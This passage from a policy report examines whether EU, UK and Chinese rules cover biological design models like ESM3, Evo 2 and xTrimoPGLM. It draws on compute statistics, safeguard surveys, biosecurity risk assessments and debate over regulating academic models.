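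### Binding changes in 2026

None of the binding changes of 2026 is aimed at protein or genome models, though some could affect their developers.

An amended Cybersecurity Law with a new article on AI took effect on 1 January. The article provides for state support for AI research and better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new obligations for developers. Rules on human-like AI companions took effect on 15 July but do not concern biology.

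China's State Council Order 818, *生物医学新技术临床研究和临床转化应用管理条例* (2025), has been in force since 1 May. It covers new biomedical technologies, which it defines as medical methods that act on human cells or molecules and that Chinese doctors do not yet use. According to Xinhua's summary (2025), researchers need evidence from non-clinical studies, then academic and ethics reviews, and must register the study with the health ministry, which can stop it. Clinical use needs separate approval. These rules would apply to a gene therapy designed with a genome model once researchers wanted to try it on patients, but not to the model itself, because software that proposes a sequence does not act on anyone's cells.

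Export controls could matter more for open weights. In June the commerce ministry began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the strongest Chinese models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Controls had followed by late October, and Concordia AI described them in a headline as "not the end of open weight". The talks concerned the most advanced models from companies such as Alibaba and Zhipu, so they were about chatbots and coding agents.

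### Do the rules miss these models, or does oversight lie elsewhere?

There is a strong case that Chinese law misses protein models because its algorithm rules are about what the public sees and hears. Filing and security assessments depend on influence over public opinion, the content rules are largely political, and the interim measures do not cover models without public users. A powerful virus model with open weights probably does not have to file, even though a mediocre public chatbot does.

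Another reading is that China supervises science through the institutions that do it. Universities and institutes depend on state money. Under the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the authorities can stop a project that breaches research ethics, take back public funds and bar the researchers from state grants for a time. Ethics committees can examine purely computational work, and the Biosecurity Law makes each organisation responsible for the safety of its own research. These rules apply to Tsinghua University as a co-developer of xTrimoPGLM. Its security research centre, Tsinghua CISS, has devoted a podcast to AI and biology that covers China's policy tools and safety at every stage from model to laboratory.

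That account is right about powers but much weaker on practice. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese ethics committee delaying or changing the release of a protein model, so it is hard to know whether committees ask about misuse at all. Each committee also belongs to the institution whose work it reviews, and its members are more likely to be experienced in patient consent than in viral protein design. Grants give the state little control over a company that funds its own research, as BioMap could. The reviews also produce nothing that outsiders can check, whereas a filing at least produces a public number.

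A committee can stop a project or ask its developers to remove data, but only before they post the weights. The institutional reading therefore describes how China could supervise these models, but it is weaker evidence that China does.

The non-binding frameworks could still become law. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which official policy was treating as a security risk by May. Biological design could also get a mandatory standard, now that the regulator has named it as a risk. Such a standard would close the gap only if it covered developers who publish model weights, because the existing rules apply only once someone opens a service to the public.

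## Which models fall outside all three sets of rules, and how much that matters

No law in the EU, the UK or China clearly requires the developers of ESM3, Evo 2, AlphaFold 3, xTrimoPGLM or RFdiffusion to check before release whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. How much this matters depends partly on how many other models are in the same position and how dangerous they are.

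### The five models side by side

The table covers rules on the models themselves. It leaves out laws on weapons, pathogens, exports and medical products, which apply to what people do with a model. ESM3 has two rows because its largest version took 400 times as much compute to train as the open version.

| Model | EU: duties for general-purpose models | UK: duties on model developers | China: algorithm rules |
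|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest | Probably outside: enough compute, but it generates proteins, not language | Outside: no statute covers models, and testing is by agreement | Outside unless Biohub offers its online interface to the mainland public |
| ESM3, open version | Outside: about 40 times too little compute, and no language | Outside: no statute covers models | Probably outside: a download is not a service |
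| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Probably outside: enough compute, but it generates DNA, not language | Outside: no statute covers models | Probably outside: a download is not a service |
| AlphaFold 3 | Outside: it does one narrow kind of task | Outside: its developer's agreement with the AI Security Institute is not binding | Outside unless the website serves the mainland public |
| xTrimoPGLM | Probably outside: enough compute, but it generates proteins, not language | Outside: no statute covers models | Outside in-house and probably as a download; a public design website would probably be covered |
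| RFdiffusion | Outside: far too little compute, and no language | Outside: no statute covers models | Probably outside: a download is not a service |

UK rules would treat a leading chatbot in much the same way. In the EU and China, the outcome depends on facts about the model, several of which a developer could change. Teaching the model to converse would have the largest effect. A successor to Biohub's largest ESM3 that also wrote English would meet both parts of the Commission's test for general-purpose models. In China, adding a chat assistant to a public website would probably require an algorithm filing. Neither change would improve the protein designs, although a chat assistant might make the tool easier for beginners to use.

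A developer that offered its model as a download instead of through an online interface would probably fall outside the Chinese measures, but in the EU the change would only reduce the paperwork. The Chinese rules are therefore weakest for downloadable models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### How often each reason applies

The Joint Research Centre's 2026 survey, by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, gives an idea of how much of the field these exclusions cover. It combines 383 models from Epoch AI's database with 97 others from review articles. Few models have complete information, so the counts below are out of different totals. Epoch AI's database favours influential models, so small tools are probably more common than the figures suggest.

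Most models fall outside the EU rules because they used too little compute. Among the 150 models with a known figure, the median is 2.65 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 400 times below the Commission's threshold of 10²³. Three quarters used 7.49 × 10²¹ or less, so even a model at the top of that group would need about 13 times as much compute to reach the threshold. The larger Evo 2 model used the most, at 2.25 × 10²⁴.

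Ruiz Serra and colleagues don't count the models above 10²³, but their averages show that there are at least a few:

- The 150 models used about 6 × 10²² FLOP on average, or 9 × 10²⁴ in total.
- Evo 2, the largest ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM account for 3.9 × 10²⁴ of the total.
- The lowest three quarters account for at most 0.8 × 10²⁴.
- That leaves more than 4 × 10²⁴ for about 35 models. Their average is above 10²³, so at least one of them must be as well.

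At least five biological models, counting Biohub's ESMC 6B, were trained with more than 10²³ operations. In an early count for the 2023 US executive order, Epoch AI found only xTrimoPGLM above that threshold and more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of it.

Estimates differ on how quickly the compute used to train the largest biology models is growing. Ruiz Serra and colleagues estimate that it has grown 9.4 times a year, and warn that some models could soon approach the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown after that. The largest protein and genome models fit the slowdown better. Evo 2, released about 19 months after xTrimoPGLM finished training in mid-2023, used less than four times as much compute, whereas growth of 9.4 times a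 year would have meant more than 30 times as much.

In the EU, the kind of output matters mainly for the few models trained with enough compute to be covered. Ruiz Serra and colleagues class 85 of 130 models as "language" models because they process amino acids or DNA letters much as a chatbot processes words. They use the label in a technical sense, not as an interpretation of the AI Act. Even if the AI Office adopted the same usage in its guidelines, most of the 85 would still fall outside the rules because they used too little compute. The change would matter for Evo 2, the largest ESM3 model, xTrimoPGLM and ESMC 6B.

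A model's research purpose affects its legal treatment less often than the debate suggests. The EU research exemption matters only for models that meet the general-purpose test, the UK imposes no duties that would need an exemption, and whether the Chinese measures apply depends on public access, not purpose.

Most releases probably fall outside China's rules because they don't provide a service to the public. In Epoch AI's newer database of 1,196 models, about 58% come with open code for running them and 23% with open weights, while only 3.8% are available only through a programming interface. Biologists typically publish a paper with files that others can run themselves.

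### Who builds the models

Academic organisations helped develop 85% of the 383 models, industry 38%, research collectives 8% and government bodies 5%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a model can have several developers, and at least 23% of the models must have had both academic and industrial developers. An exemption for "academic" models would need a rule for these joint projects, such as the xTrimoPGLM family, which BioMap built with Tsinghua University.

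The national figures overlap in the same way. Ruiz Serra and colleagues link 200 models to the United States, 121 to China, 69 to the EU and 56 to the UK. These figures add up to 446, but the count covers only 381 models. A model with authors in Boston, Oxford and Munich counts once each for the US, the UK and the EU. The researchers found 30 models with both American and Chinese authors, 27 with American and British authors, and 26 with American and EU authors. The figures therefore show how many models each jurisdiction contributed to, not its share of the field.

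Authors from a single country produced 108 of the American models, 71 of the Chinese ones and 31 of the EU ones. More than half of the EU's models were therefore made with a partner outside the EU.

An author's location makes little difference under the AI Act but matters more for the informal controls in the UK and China, which work through the institutions that employ or fund researchers. A British funder can attach conditions to the Oxford part of a project, and an ethics committee in Beijing can review the Tsinghua part, but neither has any control over the 108 models with only American authors.

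The organisations with the most compute do not build most of the models. The median model built by industry alone used 9.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 250 times the 3.5 × 10¹⁹ used by the median model built by academia alone. A compute threshold therefore mainly covers companies and a few well-funded non-profits. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of published models, but companies account for a far larger share of the 72 models it considers notable. Epoch AI has little information about models that drug companies build and keep private, and there could be many of them.

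### Few developers document any precautions

Being outside the rules would matter less if developers took precautions anyway, but few report doing so. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the 1,196 models it studied. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading chatbots, which its database includes because biologists use them. Among the other models the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Epoch AI's percentages imply that 11 of the 17 used safety techniques after the main training run, six filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data, and one screened its outputs.

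Formal checks before release are equally rare. Only 2.5% of the models, about 30, had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were chatbots. The remaining dozen or so included Evo 2. The earlier, smaller survey by Villalobos and Atanasov similarly found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any safeguard, although the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

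These figures include only safeguards that developers described in writing. Epoch AI used a language model to extract the information from papers and checked every reported safeguard by hand, but it could have missed a filter that a developer added to a website without describing it. It also did not assess whether the safeguards work. The low figures are worrying only to the extent that the models are dangerous, and many models need no safeguards. For example, a program that predicts whether an industrial enzyme will survive high temperatures has little to filter.

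### How dangerous are the models?

Researchers usually measure the danger by uplift, the extra ability a tool gives an attacker. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used this idea in their assessment of AI-enabled biological tools. A model that can design a harmful protein provides little uplift if the attacker could have got something just as harmful from nature or older software.

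Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed published evidence on AI and biological risk but ran no experiments. According to Qureshi and colleagues, they accept that today's biological tools are highly capable but consider them unlikely to add to real-world risk. They also note that there are few robust models of biological risk, which makes any assessment difficult, including a reassuring one. Their paper first appeared in January 2025, before the release of Evo 2 and before the Arc Institute tested complete virus designs in the laboratory. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so the result does not refute the paper, but it shows that the tools have become more capable since the review.

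Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more worried about general models such as chatbots. They argue that safety tests underestimate the danger by assuming that making a biological weapon depends on hands-on skills that nobody can put into words. They want better benchmarks, built from the separate tasks an attacker would have to complete, and think that broader measures may still be necessary. Their evidence is about chatbots, whose largest providers already have to assess biological risk under the AI Act. It does not show that protein models are dangerous, but it weakens the argument that they can be ignored because only an expert could use their output, since a chatbot might supply some of the missing expertise.

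Part of the disagreement is about how to add up small effects. Qureshi and colleagues report that Peppin and colleagues expect a tool to contribute meaningfully only if it can change the whole path to an attack by itself. Qureshi and colleagues counter with a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, who modelled an attack as a chain of steps and showed that making several steps easier raises the chance of success. The model assumes that attackers' abilities follow a power law, with many weak actors and few strong ones.

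A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both sides can be right. Suppose an attack takes seven independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each one. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance about doubles to 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or 1.6%, even though no step has become easy.

If the other three steps, such as obtaining materials, each have only a 10% chance of success, the tool still doubles the overall chance, but from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 7,700. A sceptic will point out that the attack remains very unlikely. Someone worried about a pandemic will answer that doubling a small chance of a very large disaster is still serious. Better data on the difficult steps would narrow the disagreement, but would not settle how much weight to give rare catastrophes.

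The most systematic evidence on specialised models comes from the Global Risk Index, a 2025 project by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It scored 57 leading tools on their misusable abilities, maturity and availability.

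| Result | Number of the 57 tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives 13 tools a red rating, which indicates high concern. According to RAND, several of them could help predict how a dangerous virus might escape immunity. More than 60% of the 13, or at least eight, are open source.

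The index helps decide which tools deserve a closer look. Zakaria describes deeper, hands-on testing as a later stage, so a red rating is a judgement about what a tool could do, not a measurement of uplift. The 57 tools were also the leading ones, so the results do not show that 23% of all biological models are dangerous. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index team did not name the tools it rated. Outsiders therefore cannot check the ratings or find out whether ESM3 or Evo 2 is among the 13.

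The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a separate capability-based assessment in July 2025, which Qureshi and colleagues use to link what particular tools can do to the steps of an attack. This is more useful to a regulator than a compute figure because it identifies what a model contributes and to which step. But like the index, it relies on expert judgement about the tools.

Both assessments will soon be out of date. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found that almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and that developers and policymakers still have no clear, consistent boundaries for the riskiest capabilities. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has asked the British government to run a broad risk assessment of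 biological tools and repeat it regularly. RAND is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear and let developers estimate the risk of their own, though RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

Evo 2's developers withheld dangerous training data, but this precaution reduces the risk only partly. Ruiz Serra and colleagues cite Evo 2 as a case where it did not fully limit the model's abilities. They conclude that controls on data are necessary but insufficient, and that rules on the models deserve equal attention. According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a model may learn something about one group of organisms from data on another because living things share ancestors, and nobody yet knows how far that goes.

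AI agents, which are general models that carry out tasks by using other software, could also make specialised models easier to misuse. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience says he expects biologists to send their questions to agents that run narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, warned in a July 2026 brief that such combinations could make biological capabilities more accessible. EU law can address part of this problem because the general model's provider may have to assess systemic risks. An attacker who runs the protein model directly avoids that check.

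### What scientists have promised

Some protein designers have voluntarily accepted limits on their work. In March 2024 a group of them published commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design. More than 100 scientists have signed, including David Baker, whose group built RFdiffusion. The signatories promise to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, to help improve that screening, and to report research practices that worry them.

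The promise about DNA orders is the most concrete. It commits British signatories to much the same steps that their government's voluntary screening guidance recommends, and it also applies to signatories in countries with no guidance. But it covers only orders from the signatories' own laboratories, not from people who download their models.

The commitments also cover only the individual scientists who signed them, not their universities or companies, and a scientist who breaks them faces no formal penalty. They do not require anyone to withhold a model's weights. They were written for protein design, so developers of genome models could reasonably say that the commitments do not apply to them. Epoch AI's figures on safeguards suggest that most of the field has not adopted comparable practices, although most developers never signed the commitments.

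According to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, more than 100 researchers also called for safeguards against the misuse of advanced AI in biology and proposed a system of access levels for biological data. They did so around the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting at which biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health later made the Asilomar principles conditions of research funding, which is an encouraging precedent. British or Chinese funders could do the same with the protein designers' commitments without a new law.

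### Should the rules cover academic models?

Academics build most of the models, which is the simplest argument for covering them. A rule that exempted every model with an academic developer would leave out 85% of the Joint Research Centre's sample, and nothing suggests that the remaining 15% poses most of the risk. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on compute, and that compute may be even less relevant to the risk of misuse. If so, a university group with modest hardware and an unusual dataset could build a more worrying model than a company with a much larger budget.

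Open release strengthens the argument, because universities usually publish their work and any check has to happen before publication. Halstead also doubts that voluntary norms will work in a large and varied field, and this concern applies most strongly to universities.

Even so, few people propose regulating every academic model. Hopkins, for example, would reserve the EU's strictest duties for the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes an option that Doni Bloomfield and others put forward in 2024. Governments would identify the riskiest design tools, whoever built them, and require developers to assess them and add suitable safeguards, such as giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise.

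Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose access controls on a narrow set of high-risk datasets, leaving most biological data open, because what a model can do is closely related to the data used to train it. This would affect academics directly, since many of them produce and use such data. The controls would also apply earlier than a rule on models, before any training takes place. The proposal comes from researchers at universities and research institutes, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and RAND, who would themselves be affected by it.

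The first argument against regulating these models is the cost of compliance. The median biological model in the Joint Research Centre's sample was trained on four specialised chips for about 121 hours, or roughly 500 chip-hours, which a laboratory could probably rent for one or two thousand dollars. Of the 155 models with a known number of chips, 49 used just one. Even a short risk assessment by an outside expert could cost more than the training. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products, but a doctoral student with a new enzyme model cannot. Some small groups would probably stop publishing their models, while the largest developers would be little affected.

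Openness also has benefits that a licensing system would reduce. Scientists can only check a model's results if they can run it, and independent testers find failures the developers missed. Ruiz Serra and colleagues report that nearly half of the models they surveyed disclose neither weights nor training code, which already makes checking difficult. They also summarise the traditional defence of open biological data, that its benefits to public health and basic science outweigh the risks from people who could often find the same information elsewhere. Restrictions could shut out scientists in poorer countries. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this concern and insist that controls "should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or countries".

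The last objection is that regulators don't yet know what to ask for. Peppin and colleagues may be right that current tools add little risk, and the red ratings in the Global Risk Index are expert judgements. Ruiz Serra and colleagues conclude that methods for assessing biological AI models do not yet exist, although EU policy, including the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act, relies on them. If governments made assessments compulsory now, many developers would produce paperwork that shows little about safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* adds that controls on models may not be enough, and society may also have to adapt to wider access to these tools. Mandatory screening of DNA orders is one way to do that and would place very little burden on most academic developers.

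These objections are much stronger against a rule for all academic models than against a rule for a few of them. If the Global Risk Index is roughly right, 13 of the 1,131 tools the team found, or about 1%, are of greatest concern. The real number is probably higher, because the team scored only 57 tools, but it could still be a small part of the field. Requiring risk assessments from the developers of a few dozen tools would not burden the student with the enzyme model. It would also address the evidence problem, because the assessments would produce the missing measurements.

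A narrow rule would therefore have to depend on what a model can do or what data it was trained on, rather than on whether its developers work at a university or how much compute they used. Such a rule is harder to write than a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, because developers need to know in advance whether it applies to them. A public list of dangerous models would give the clearest notice but, like the ranking that Halstead wanted officials to keep private, it would help attackers. A regulator could instead publish a short description of the capabilities and types of data that trigger an assessment, tell the affected developers privately, and require any group that trains on the listed data to ask before publishing the weights.
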